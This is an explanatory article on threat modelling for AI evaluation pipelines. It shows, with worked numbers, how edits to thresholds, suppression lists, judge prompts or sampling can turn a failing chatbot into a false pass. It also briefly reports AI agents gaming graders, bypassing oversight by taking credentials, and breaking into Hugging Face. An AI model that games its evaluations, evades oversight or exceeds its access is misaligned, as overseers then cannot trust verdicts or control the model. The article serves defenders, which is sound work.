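# Threat models for AI evaluation pipelines: insiders, CI/CD compromise and supply-chain attacks on configuration

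## What an AI evaluation pipeline is and what a threat model does

An AI evaluation pipeline automatically collects an AI system's outputs, grades them and reports a result. Companies run these pipelines before they release a system and again once customers are using it. The result, or verdict, is usually a pass, a fail or an alert, and it can lead a manager to approve a release or an engineer to start an investigation. People outside the company may also rely on it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, includes business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports.

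A threat model is a written account of what a system's owner wants to protect, who might attack it and how, which defences are in place, and what the account excludes. Security engineers have long written threat models for ordinary software, but an evaluation pipeline needs its own because an attacker may only want a passing result, rather than stolen data or control of machines. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) argues that traditional security assessments often overlook risks of this kind, since attackers on AI systems increasingly aim to manipulate the system's output. The paper surveys examples and does not count attacks, so it is better evidence that this shift is happening than of how large it is.

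### One run, from trigger to verdict

In this invented example, a company runs a customer-support chatbot. Each night a pipeline samples 2,000 of the chatbot's conversations. A judge, here a language model, reads each one and marks it as a violation if the chatbot broke a rule, for instance by promising a refund that company policy rules out. If more than 20 conversations (1% of the sample) are violations, the pipeline blocks the chatbot's next release. The parts of this pipeline resemble those of products on the market.

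The run begins with a trigger. Software teams commonly automate such work with CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), which builds, tests and releases software whenever it changes. On GitHub, which offers a CI/CD platform, the instructions for a run are in a workflow file in the same repository as the code. A proposed code change, a person or a schedule can start the workflow. The invented pipeline runs on a schedule.

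The platform passes the job to a runner, the machine that executes it. GitHub's own runners use a fresh virtual machine for each run, but companies can also use their own machines. The runner fetches the pipeline's code and configuration. It also needs credentials to open the conversation logs and call the judge.

A configuration file is a file of settings that people write. In the invented pipeline it holds five things:

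- the threshold of 1%;
- the name of the judge model;
- the judge's prompt, which defines a violation;
- the sampling rate, which yields 2,000 conversations a night;
- the suppression list, which names findings that the pipeline ignores, such as a known false alarm.

Commercial tools have similar settings. Grafana's *Configure online evaluation* lists the judge model, its prompts, filters on which outputs to grade, a sampling rate, and the value that counts as a pass. Without that value, the product records a score but gives no verdict. AWS's *Create online evaluation* describes a command that writes the evaluators and sampling rate to a local file before deployment. In AWS's Python toolkit, a sampling rate of 1.0 means 1% of interactions, so an engineer who takes it to mean 100% would accidentally leave 99% of interactions ungraded.

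A state file is one that the pipeline writes and then reads back on its next run. The invented pipeline's state file holds the last conversation graded, which marks where the next run should start; a baseline violation rate from earlier nights, which makes a sudden rise visible; and a list of findings already reported, which prevents the same fault from raising an alarm every night. A fresh runner has no data from earlier runs, so the state file must be stored elsewhere, and anyone who can write to that location can influence the next result.

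Data left over from earlier runs can also distort a result by accident. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that in internal tests, the company's model, Claude, gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the code history from previous attempts.

Once the configuration and state are loaded, the runner collects the sample and sends each conversation to the judge with the judge's prompt. It drops any finding on the suppression list, counts the remaining violations and compares the count with the threshold. Then it saves the new state and sends the verdict to the release system and to the manager who decides on the release.

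The count is only an estimate. If the assistant breaks a rule in exactly 1% of all its conversations, the sample will contain more than 20 violations on about 44% of nights by chance. A count of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* recommends tracking such intervals for live traffic, but the invented pipeline uses only the count, as a simple gate would. When the rate is near the limit, the verdict often changes from night to night, so a pass that somebody arranged would not look odd.

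### Tests before release and monitoring in live use

Tests before release run the AI system on inputs the company has prepared. Anthropic recommends running them on every change to the agent and every model upgrade. These tests are reproducible and their failures don't affect customers, but they can give false confidence if the prepared inputs differ from what customers ask. Monitoring in live use grades real conversations. It catches problems that nobody thought to test for, but only after they have reached users, and there is usually no correct answer to compare with. According to hamel.dev, monitoring is therefore likely to rely more on language-model judges, and tests in CI more on fixed, deterministic checks.

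The difference changes what a defender can check. A prepared test set stays the same until somebody edits it, so a company can record its exact contents and notice a change. Live conversations are new every day, and the judge reads whatever customers type in them. The invented pipeline grades live conversations, as a monitor does, and its verdict decides on a release, as a test's does. It therefore takes in untrusted text every night, and an attacker who manipulates its verdict could influence the release decision.

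### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security engineers try to protect a system's confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, so a company loses it if a competitor reads the judge's prompt. Availability means that the system is there when people need it. The company loses this if the judge's provider is down and no verdict arrives. Integrity means that the data are correct and the system works as it should. A changed threshold is a loss of integrity, and it is the hardest of the three failures to notice because a verdict still arrives on time and looks like any other.

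An evaluation result always depends on both the AI system and the test set-up, and the set-up can change it greatly. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers. A researcher at the company then found faults in the grading and the tasks; one rule marked 96.12 as wrong because it expected 96.124991. After the fixes, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score was 95%. Everyone involved wanted an accurate score, but an attacker could distort it by changing the same grading rules, tasks and software.

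The basic tool for detecting changes is the hash, a short string computed from the contents of a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, recommends checksums and hashing for verifying code and data, and includes test data among the assets to check. A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that the file was right to begin with. A state file is harder to check this way because it is supposed to change every night.

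### The four steps of threat modelling

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) divides threat modelling into four steps: set the scope, find the threats, choose countermeasures, and review the result for gaps. These steps correspond closely to four questions that OWASP says underlie most methods: what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond, and whether that response is good enough.

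Scoping a threat model usually starts with a data-flow diagram. Rectangles stand for outside parties, circles for processes, pairs of parallel lines for stored data, and arrows for data moving between them. Dashed lines mark trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parties with different rights. A diagram of the invented pipeline would show customers and the judge's provider as rectangles, the sampling and grading programs as circles, and the conversation log, the configuration and the state as stores. One dashed line would separate customers from the log, because anyone can write to the assistant. Another would separate the runner from the judge's provider, which is a different company with its own staff and machines.

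In the second step, the team goes through the diagram and lists threats. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, each entry should name the attacker, the preconditions, the action and the consequences. For the invented pipeline, one entry might read, "An engineer who can edit the configuration without review raises the threshold shortly before the nightly run, and the company releases an assistant that breaks its rules more often than the approved limit allows." An entry like "configuration tampering" would be too vague for anyone to know what to fix.

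The entries in the threat model are the basis for choosing countermeasures. Here, any change to the threshold could require a second person's approval, and the release system could reject verdicts from an unapproved configuration. Microsoft advises against waiting for a perfect defence, because a partial one that slows an attacker or limits the damage is still useful, especially when layered with others. Each countermeasure becomes a tracked task with its own test.

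The review is meant to find what the team missed, and much of that comes from assumptions. Microsoft's examples include assuming that open-source dependencies contain no malicious code and that every authenticated user means well. An evaluation team could easily make both assumptions without writing them down.

### STRIDE

For the second step, many teams use STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat. For each element of the diagram, the team considers whether any of the six applies.

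| Category | Meaning | Example in the invented pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | An outsider logs in with an engineer's stolen password and approves a configuration change. |
| Tampering | Changing data without authority | Someone raises the threshold from 1% to 3%, so that 60 violations still pass. |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | An engineer adds an entry to the suppression list through a shared account, and no log ties the entry to a person. |
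| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people without the right to see it | The judge's prompt appears in a job log that contractors can read. |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Someone uses up the company's quota with the judge's provider, and the run ends without a verdict. |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that the system did not grant | A job that should only read conversations finds a credential that also lets it rewrite the pipeline's code. |

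The categories overlap in practice. Dhandapani (2025), in *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines*, illustrates each one with real incidents and classifies the 2021 attack on Codecov, a code-testing service, as spoofing. But Dhandapani also describes the attacker modifying a script that customers trusted, which is tampering by Microsoft's definition. The label matters little as long as the threat is on the list. One kind of threat can also lead to another. If the release system in the example treats a missing verdict as a pass, an attacker can get the release through by using up the judge's quota.

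Microsoft itself warns that STRIDE is no substitute for thinking like an attacker and can miss serious design flaws. One remedy is to write out concrete scenarios, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) does for an AI system that scores grant applications. Three of its six scenarios apply almost unchanged to the invented pipeline, and none of the three requires fooling the grading model. In the first, an insider or a compromised piece of software alters scores after the model produces them. In the second, the operator runs the wrong model or the wrong scoring rubric, by mistake or on purpose. In the third, the model reads a submission from which someone has removed whatever would have lowered the score.

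### Human oversight as an attackable system

Ditz and colleagues, who work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Freiburg, applied the four steps to a related safeguard, human oversight. People watch an AI system in operation and step in when it goes wrong, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Earlier research had mostly examined how well overseers do this. To study how someone might attack the overseers, Ditz and colleagues modelled the whole arrangement, including the people, as an IT application.

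Their diagram has six elements: the users, the AI system, the overseers, the software that supports the overseers, the overseers' superiors, and an external advisory board. The overseers appear as a process, like a program, with more connections than anything else in the picture. The researchers found five trust boundaries:

- between the users and the AI system;
- between the users and the overseers, who receive the users' complaints and reports;
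- between the AI system and the overseers;
- between the overseers and their superiors;
- between the overseers and the advisory board, which issues guidelines but holds no rights inside the system.

Such a boundary normally marks a difference in what each side may read, write or run. Ditz and colleagues add the right to intervene, which puts the overseers above the AI system because they can correct it or shut it down.

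The list of assets likewise includes both technical and human elements. It covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, along with four conditions for effective oversight: overseers must understand the system, have the power to change what it does, control their own actions, and want the right things. Attackers can target each of these. If an intruder steals an overseer's password, every record shows the intruder's actions as the overseer's. Bribery corrupts overseers' motives, while coercion takes away control of their own actions. Flooding their network with traffic can cut them off from a system that keeps running. The threat model also includes an AI agent that obtains an overseer's credentials and so bypasses oversight entirely.

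Ditz and colleagues conclude that oversight, introduced to reduce risk, creates a new attack surface, and that neglecting its security could even increase the risk. As a minimum they propose intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency about components, staff training, and red teaming, in which an independent group attacks the system to find its weaknesses. They did not attack a real installation, and they leave it to practitioners to estimate how easy each attack would be and how much harm it would do. The paper makes a good case that the weaknesses exist but does not show how often attackers exploit them.

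The argument also applies to automated evaluation, since a pipeline that can block a release is also a safeguard with power over an AI system. The diagram needs two changes first. Ditz and colleagues did not need the symbol for stored data, but an evaluation pipeline does, because its configuration and state are stored data. They also drew no boundary between the overseers and their software, so people and the tools they use share one level of trust. An evaluation pipeline needs a boundary there, because an engineer who may propose a new threshold should not automatically be able to put it into force.

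## What to protect first: the integrity of the verdict

Scoping a threat model also produces a list of assets to protect. For an evaluation pipeline, these would be the verdict and its evidence, the credentials, the users' data, the test set, the judge's prompt, and the pipeline's availability.

No team can guard all of these equally well, so it has to rank them. For each asset it can work out who relies on it, what harm would follow from its loss, and how soon anyone would notice. The delay matters because the harm usually continues until somebody notices. For the invented chatbot pipeline, the ranking might look like this:

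| Rank and asset | Who relies on it | Harm from its loss | When someone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verdict and evidence | The release manager, the release system, people outside the company | The company releases a chatbot that the tests would have stopped | Perhaps only when customers complain |
| 2. Credentials | The runner, the judge's provider, whoever owns the logs | A thief reads the logs, runs up bills or changes the pipeline | Within days if the thief uses them heavily, otherwise perhaps never |
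| 3. Customers' conversations | Customers | Private details leak for good | Often when the data turn up elsewhere |
| 4. Test set | Anyone who compares one release with another | Scores rise although the chatbot has not improved | Slowly |
| 5. Judge's prompt | The team that grades the chatbot | An outsider learns what the judge overlooks | Slowly |
| 6. Availability | The release manager | A release waits | The same night |

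The evidence in the first row includes the sampled conversations, the judge's mark on each one, the count, and a record of the configuration that produced it. Nobody can check a verdict afterwards without this evidence. For example, NIST suggests that evaluators review transcripts for signs that the tested model cheated, but that review is unreliable if somebody could have edited the transcripts.

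Some of these positions depend on the example. The test set ranks low because the invented pipeline grades live conversations, and the judge's prompt does because the chatbot's customers have little to gain from fooling the judge. In the grant-scoring system described in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applicants have a great deal to gain. An applicant who knows exactly how the model behaves can tailor a proposal to its biases, so the main defence is to keep the model and the rubric confidential.

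The assets also depend on one another, so a team can't protect a verdict by guarding only the program that computes it. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) describes an experiment with scripted attacks on the evaluation of machine-learning work, with 40 attempts on each of three tasks. Some attacks changed the grading code and others leaked data that the model should not have had in training. With no defences, both kinds succeeded every time. Locking the grading code with a hash stopped all the attacks on it, but the leaks still succeeded every time. Blocking only the leaks left the grading code just as exposed as before. Because the attacks were scripted, the figures measure how well the defences worked, not how often anyone would try such attacks.

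In the first row, the team needs to protect QA integrity, which means that the verdict follows from the approved tests, run as approved on the named system, and reaches its readers unaltered. The worst loss is a false pass, which is a passing verdict for a system that would have failed the approved tests.

### What a false pass costs

Suppose that 10% of a company's candidate releases have a serious defect. The gate catches 90% of the defective ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are defective and 900 are sound. The gate passes 10 defective releases and 855 sound ones, so about 1.2% of the releases that pass (10 of 865) are defective.

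Now suppose that somebody alters the gate so that it catches only half as many defects, or none.

| State of the gate | Defective releases passed | Sound releases passed | Chance that a passed release is defective | Releases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as approved | 10 | 855 | 1.2% | 135 |
| Catches 45% of defects | 55 | 855 | 6.0% | 90 |
| Passes everything | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0 |

In the last row a pass carries no information, since a release that passes is as likely to be defective as an untested one. Yet each report still says "pass", just as it did when the gate worked. The change could be detected only from the record over many releases, and only slowly. A working gate passes 86.5% of candidates, so it will pass 20 in a row by chance about 5.5% of the time. If the company produces one candidate a week, nearly five months could go by before an unbroken run of passes looked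 suspicious. An attacker who wants only one bad release to go out needs to change only one verdict, which leaves no pattern to detect.

The 10% understates the damage, because people relax other safeguards after a pass. Suppose the company normally gives an untested release to a fifth of its customers for a week while staff read the conversations, but skips that week after a pass. Without a gate, 100 defective releases would each reach a fifth of the customers, which is equivalent to 20 reaching everyone (assuming the trial week exposes every defect). A working gate would reduce that to 10. If the gate were corrupted to pass everything, all 100 would reach everyone, which is five times the exposure at a company that knows it has no gate and so still runs the trial week.

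When the gate blocks a sound release, the error tends to get corrected because engineers who want to ship it read the conversations behind the verdict and find the mistake. An outage also gets fixed because it holds up the release. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) similarly argues that, for AI systems in general, companies already have strong commercial reasons to keep their services available, because an outage immediately costs them revenue, but that integrity gets too little attention from both industry and government.

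*AI Sandboxes* (2026), which sets out a threat model for isolated test environments, treats false assurance as a separate kind of failure. It calls this "evidentiary corruption", which covers changes to the test apparatus and to the record of the test. Rereading the graded outputs may not expose a tampered system. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), every judge accepted a system with a hidden harmful instruction because it made the same decisions as the clean system on the ordinary tests.

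### Who relies on verdicts outside the company

People who never see the pipeline are the least likely to spot a false pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names users, policymakers, investors and insurers as groups that need to verify AI companies' safety promises. Most outside assessments use public information, which rarely reveals the exact test conditions or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Kumari reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*).

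Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits each company to four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed on 3 December to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee review compliance by 31 January.

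These commitments are weak. The accord has no legal force, as Eastland noted in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* when the companies signed it, although its text leaves room for later legislation. It does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The December dates cover the hiring of auditors, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no deadline for them to finish their work.

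The auditors' task is nonetheless close to a check of QA integrity. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the accord asks them to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". How well they can do this depends on what they see. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a "confirmatory" type of assessment, in which outsiders examine how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. If an insider has altered the results before the assessor arrives, even a careful assessor could unknowingly confirm a false pass.

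Brundage and colleagues deal with this problem by grading audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company gives them. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The lowest level matches the best current practice.

OpenAI's agreements with four research groups give an idea of what the new audits may look like. The company announced them in November 2026 and said the work supports its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each group will examine. Apollo Research will have access to some unreleased models and to records of flagged behaviour and interventions, and will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developers. Transluce will look for gaps in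 OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

So at least two of the four will work under restrictions, using material that OpenAI's own evaluation and monitoring produced. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company may withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the access to deepen.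 Talking to staff matters particularly for QA integrity, because an engineer may know about a changed threshold that no document mentions.

Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of even a sound audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest, including checks for configuration drift.

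### The case for putting credentials first

Many security engineers would protect credentials first, and the known mass attacks on development pipelines support that choice, since they went after passwords, tokens and keys. A thief can use or sell a stolen key the same day without knowing anything about the company it came from. Altering a verdict requires knowledge of one particular pipeline and benefits only someone who wants a particular result. Banerjee and Aarne, who study tampering with the models themselves, leave profit-seeking criminals off their list of likely attackers because such tampering pays so little.

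The best evidence for this view is a breach at Braintrust, whose platform other companies use to evaluate and monitor their AI systems. In May 2026 hackers got into a Braintrust cloud account, and the known damage concerned the keys that customers use to call AI models. The hackers probably gained access to these keys. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the intrusion affected at least one customer and that three others saw suspicious spikes in their use of AI providers.

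By contrast, there appears to be no publicly documented case, as of early December 2026, of an outsider altering the result of an AI evaluation. The nearest thing is a simulation of an attack on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that an attacker could shift the ranking with about a thousand votes if the site had no defences against bots. OpenAI's agents exposed internal datasets and service credentials when they broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, in July 2026. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, according to *The Eval That Hacked Its Way to the Answer Key*, a blog post about the incident.

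A practical argument for protecting credentials first is that most outsiders need to steal one before they can change anything. A team that guards its credentials well therefore also blocks most outside attacks on the verdict, so it might lose very little by putting them first.

That is a good reason to spend money on credentials early and to rank them second. The ranking also determines what a company does after a theft. The invented pipeline's runner has to save a new state file every night, so whoever steals its credential can write one too. A team that cares mainly about credentials will replace the stolen one and close the incident, while a team that cares mainly about the verdict will also identify the verdicts issued while the thief had access and rerun those tests. Braintrust advised its customers to revoke their old keys, create new ones and check the timestamps, which was sensible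 advice for stopping misuse of the keys. Those steps would not have revealed whether an intruder had changed a score, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone did.

Insiders don't need to steal credentials, and they have motives that a criminal gang lacks. Banerjee and Aarne list ideology, recruitment by a foreign state and personal grievance. A more ordinary motive is a manager's bonus that depends on the launch date. Banerjee and Aarne also cite the Volkswagen emissions fraud as a warning about executives who answer to nobody. Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle allegations that it had cheated on emissions tests, so a false result can evidently be worth a great deal to the organisation being tested. Outsiders may also have a financial interest in a result, since Struct, a site that lists prediction markets, shows one that pays out according to the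 Chatbot Arena ranking.

The lack of documented attacks on the verdict is weaker evidence that they are rare than it seems, because a successful false pass leaves nothing to investigate, whereas stolen keys show up in somebody's bill, as they did for Braintrust's customers. Without documented cases, we also can't argue that such attacks are common. The available evidence suggests that credential theft is more frequent, and a team that expects only outside criminals could reasonably protect credentials first. The case for protecting the verdict first rests on how much harm a false pass does before anyone notices, and on the risk from people who already have access.

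### When another asset should come first

The ranking changes when a different loss would be worse or harder to undo. A company that discovers a falsified evaluation can rerun it in a night, but it can't make a leaked test set secret again. If a benchmark is valuable only because no model has seen its questions, its owner should rank the secrecy of the test set first, because a leak casts doubt on every later score, even those nobody tampered with. Public benchmarks already have this problem. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, NIST found three instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 solving a task with a solution it had found online, and one of OpenAI's o3 doing the same. The owner of a leaked set has to write new questions, and scores on the new set are not directly comparable with the old ones.

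Medical data are another exception. Ditz and colleagues describe an AI system that advises doctors, where overseers can judge the recommendations only if they see detailed patient information. An evaluation pipeline for such a system would copy that information into its samples, its judge's inputs and perhaps its logs. A leak harms patients directly and nobody can reverse it, so confidentiality should come first, even if that means keeping less evidence for each verdict.

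For a company that sells evaluation as a service, credentials are probably the first thing to protect. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, commenting on the Braintrust incident to SecurityWeek, described such tools as credential warehouses, because one break-in exposes the accounts of many customers. Each customer may still put the integrity of its own verdicts first.

Availability can also rank higher than last. Suppose a monitor watches an AI agent that sends payments, and the agent keeps working when the monitor is down. During an hour's outage, every payment goes through ungraded, which is as bad as an hour of false passes. If the agent stops whenever the monitor does, the same outage only delays payments.

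## Which parts are in scope: configuration, state files and the rest

The scope of a threat model is the set of parts that a team examines for threats. For an evaluation pipeline, the team can list these parts by starting from the verdict and tracing back to everything that could change it. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) describes a similar approach for systems in general, in which a team models the attacks on a chosen set of data and the defences around it. The guide is still a draft, although NIST announced in January 2025 that it planned to finalise it.

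Companies that handle payment cards face the same task, because the industry's security rules apply to every system that holds card data or connects to one that does. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) tells them to assume that everything is in scope until they have verified otherwise. They follow the card data from when it arrives until they delete it or pass it on, then add every system, process and person that can influence the places it passes through. An evaluation team needs both steps. If it only followed the conversations through the invented pipeline, it would find the log, the sampling program and the judge but miss the scheduler, which never touches a conversation yet determines whether any are graded.

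A scope can also be too wide to be useful. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a set of rules from the US government programme that certifies cloud services, aims to leave out components that don't affect security. It includes only what is likely to handle the government's data or affect the data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The card industry's approach is stricter, because somebody has to show that a system is harmless before leaving it out. The stricter approach suits an evaluation pipeline better, since the pipeline has few parts and the dangerous ones are easy to forget. The PCI Security Standards Council also says that attackers in data breaches commonly start with a system that the company had declared out of scope and work their way inwards.

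### Tracing back from the verdict

For an evaluation pipeline, the procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the verdict exactly as its readers receive it, and name the readers.
2. Find the program that produced it, and list everything which that program read.
3. Repeat this for each item on the list, until the trail reaches another organisation's systems or something that cannot affect the verdict.
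4. Add whatever decides when the programs run, where they run and with which rights.
5. For each item, record who can write to it, who reviews changes and where it is stored.
6. Leave an item out only if an attacker with full control of it could not change the verdict, or if a named person has accepted the risk in writing.

The test in the last step comes from the payment card industry, which considers a system properly separated if an attacker with administrator access to it still could not endanger card data.

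In the invented pipeline, the runner sends the release system a "pass" or "fail" message. Anyone who can send such a message can pass the chatbot without touching the evaluation, so the delivery channel is the first item on the list. The runner determines the result by comparing a count with the threshold in the configuration file. The count comes from the judge's marks, minus any that the suppression list removes. The marks depend on the judge model, its prompt and the conversations. The sampling rate and the marker in the state file determine which conversations are taken from the log. Step 4 adds the scheduler, the workflow file, the runner and its credentials.

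More people can usually write to an item than actually edit it. The example model in W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web's main standards body, presumes that a website's administrator has complete access to everything on the server. The same presumption makes sense for whoever administers a pipeline's storage. People who can change the access rules also count as potential writers. SLSA, a specification for protecting the software supply chain, describes a repository administrator who removes the rule requiring review, pushes a change and then restores the rule. The rule is therefore a separate item in scope, with its own writers and reviewers.

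Where each part is stored determines which safeguards apply. Code in a repository has a history and usually a reviewer. Some teams keep prompts in a database so that they can change them quickly. Promptfoo, which makes a tool for testing AI applications, points out on its blog that anyone who can write to that database can change how a model behaves without deploying any code.

A setting may also have more than one source. A person who starts a run by hand can often supply values that override the file. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, the working draft of the specification's next threat list, includes a build in which someone uses the proper code and platform but adds an unapproved parameter at launch. Programs can also load settings files that nobody specified. The project behind Node.js, the JavaScript runtime, treats it as a vulnerability in Node.js if the software loads a configuration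 file by default without documenting it. An evaluation team should therefore trace where each value came from in an actual run, rather than assume that it came from the expected file.

### The inventory for the invented pipeline

The table shows the result of the six steps. At this company, a second engineer has to approve changes to programs and the workflow file, but not changes to settings or text files.

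| Part | What a change could do | Who can write to it | Who reviews changes | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, including the workflow file | Skip violations or always report a pass | The team's engineers | A second engineer | Code repository |
| Configuration file, including the judge's prompt | Move the limit, redefine a violation or hide some | The team's engineers | Nobody | Code repository |
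| State file | Skip conversations or silence alarms | The runner, anyone with its credential, storage administrators | Nobody | Cloud storage |
| Test data (here, the conversation log) | Remove the conversations that break the rules | The logging program, database administrators and, by typing, customers | Nobody | Company database |
| Judge model | Miss violations | The provider | The provider | Provider's machines |
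| Secrets | Let a thief write to the other parts | Platform administrators | The security team, once a year | CI/CD platform |
| Job logs and saved evidence | Hide an altered result from later checks | The runner, storage administrators | Nobody | Cloud storage |
| Scheduler | Skip a run or move it to a convenient hour | Platform administrators | Nobody | CI/CD platform |
| Delivery channel | Replace a fail with a pass after the run | Anyone with the token that posts verdicts | Nobody | Release system |

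For secrets, the team should also record who can read them, since anyone who can read a credential can use it. If the pipeline tests a system before release, the team would list the prepared test set under test data, along with the people who can edit the questions and expected answers.

The table shows that nobody reviews changes to six of the nine parts, although a second person reviews every code change at this company. The company reviews what programmers have traditionally considered dangerous. For AI systems, OWASP recommends protecting prompts and agents' configuration with version control, restricted access and separate people to write, review and deploy changes. The judge's prompt should have the same protection because it affects what the judge does.

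Configuration is also harder to separate from code than the table suggests. Promptfoo's *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* tells users of its open-source evaluation tool to treat configuration files as trusted code. The tool runs custom checks and scripts named in a configuration with the user's own permissions and without a sandbox. In a pipeline built on such a tool, an engineer who may edit only the settings can in effect run any program on the runner, with access to any secrets stored there. If the company reviews changes to code but not to settings, that engineer can bypass code review.

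### Edits to the configuration

Suppose the chatbot has got worse and now breaks a rule in 2.5% of its conversations. A sample of 2,000 will contain 50 violations on average, and the limit is 20. With the approved configuration, the chatbot would pass on roughly one night in a million. Each row below changes one of the five settings and keeps everything else, including the code, the same. The last column assumes that violations fall at random among the conversations.

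| Setting | Edit | Violations counted, on average | Most that still pass | Nights on which the chatbot passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | As approved | 50 | 20 | About 1 in a million |
| Threshold | Raised from 1% to 3% | 50 | 60 | 93% |
| Suppression list | One entry hides 35 of the 50 | 15 | 20 | 92% |
| Judge model | A new judge misses 60% of violations | 20 | 20 | 56% |
| Sampling rate | Cut from 2,000 conversations to 100 | 2.5 | 1 | 28% |
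| Judge's prompt | A new exemption covers half of the violations | 25 | 20 | 18% |

The threshold is the most obvious target. Raising it to 3% changes a single digit, and the report still gives an accurate count of about 50 violations. A reader who remembers that the limit used to be 20 could spot the problem.

A suppression entry is harder to see. Suppose 35 of the 50 violations are promises of refunds that company policy rules out. An engineer adds an entry for refund promises and describes it as a known false alarm. The pipeline drops those findings before it counts, which leaves 15, or 0.75% of the sample. The report shows this low number next to the correct limit, so it looks normal unless it also lists how many findings the pipeline dropped.

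Changing the judge has a similar effect, but across all kinds of violation. The invented company might switch to a cheaper model that recognises only 40% of the violations. The count then falls to about 20, which is the limit, and the chatbot passes slightly more often than not. The engineer who made the switch may not know that the new judge is worse.

Editing the judge's prompt gives an attacker finer control. One added sentence could tell the judge to accept a refund promise if the chatbot calls it provisional. In the table, this exempts 25 of the 50 violations, and the chatbot still fails on most nights. An edit has to hide about 30 of the 50 before the chatbot is more likely to pass than fail, so an attacker who edits the prompt or the suppression list has to know which violations are common.

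Cutting the sample requires no such knowledge. With 100 conversations, the 1% limit allows one violation, and a sample stays within it on about 28% of nights. The company runs the evaluation every night and a blocked release can wait, so the chance of at least one pass over five nights is 81%. The result would be worse still if the configuration stored the limit as a count of 20, because a sample of 100 would then almost never exceed it. Small samples also make good chatbots fail more often. One with a true violation rate of 0.5% would fail on about 9% of nights with a sample of 100, compared with fewer than one night in 500 with the full sample.

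Smaller edits can have a large effect together. If the threshold were raised from 1% to 1.5%, the bad chatbot would pass on only about one night in 700. If a suppression entry hid 20 of the 50 violations, it would pass on about 3% of nights. With both changes, the pipeline counts 30 violations on average against a limit of 30, and the chatbot passes on about 55% of nights. A reviewer who saw the changes separately, perhaps months apart, could reasonably approve both. The inventory should therefore treat the configuration as one item, and the review should cover the whole file as it will run.

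Every edit in the table has an innocent explanation. Smaller samples and cheaper judges save money, and teams do need to suppress false alarms. Deciding what is in scope doesn't require knowing the motive for an edit, because a false pass does the same harm either way and the same review can stop it. Detecting such an edit is a separate task, which starts from a record of the approved file.

### The software precedent for configuration tampering

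Version 1.2 of SLSA, the current version of the software security framework, lists "Tamper with recorded expectations" as a verification threat, meaning one that undermines a defender's ability to prevent or detect the other threats. An attacker who does this changes the record of what the checking program should accept and leaves the program itself alone.

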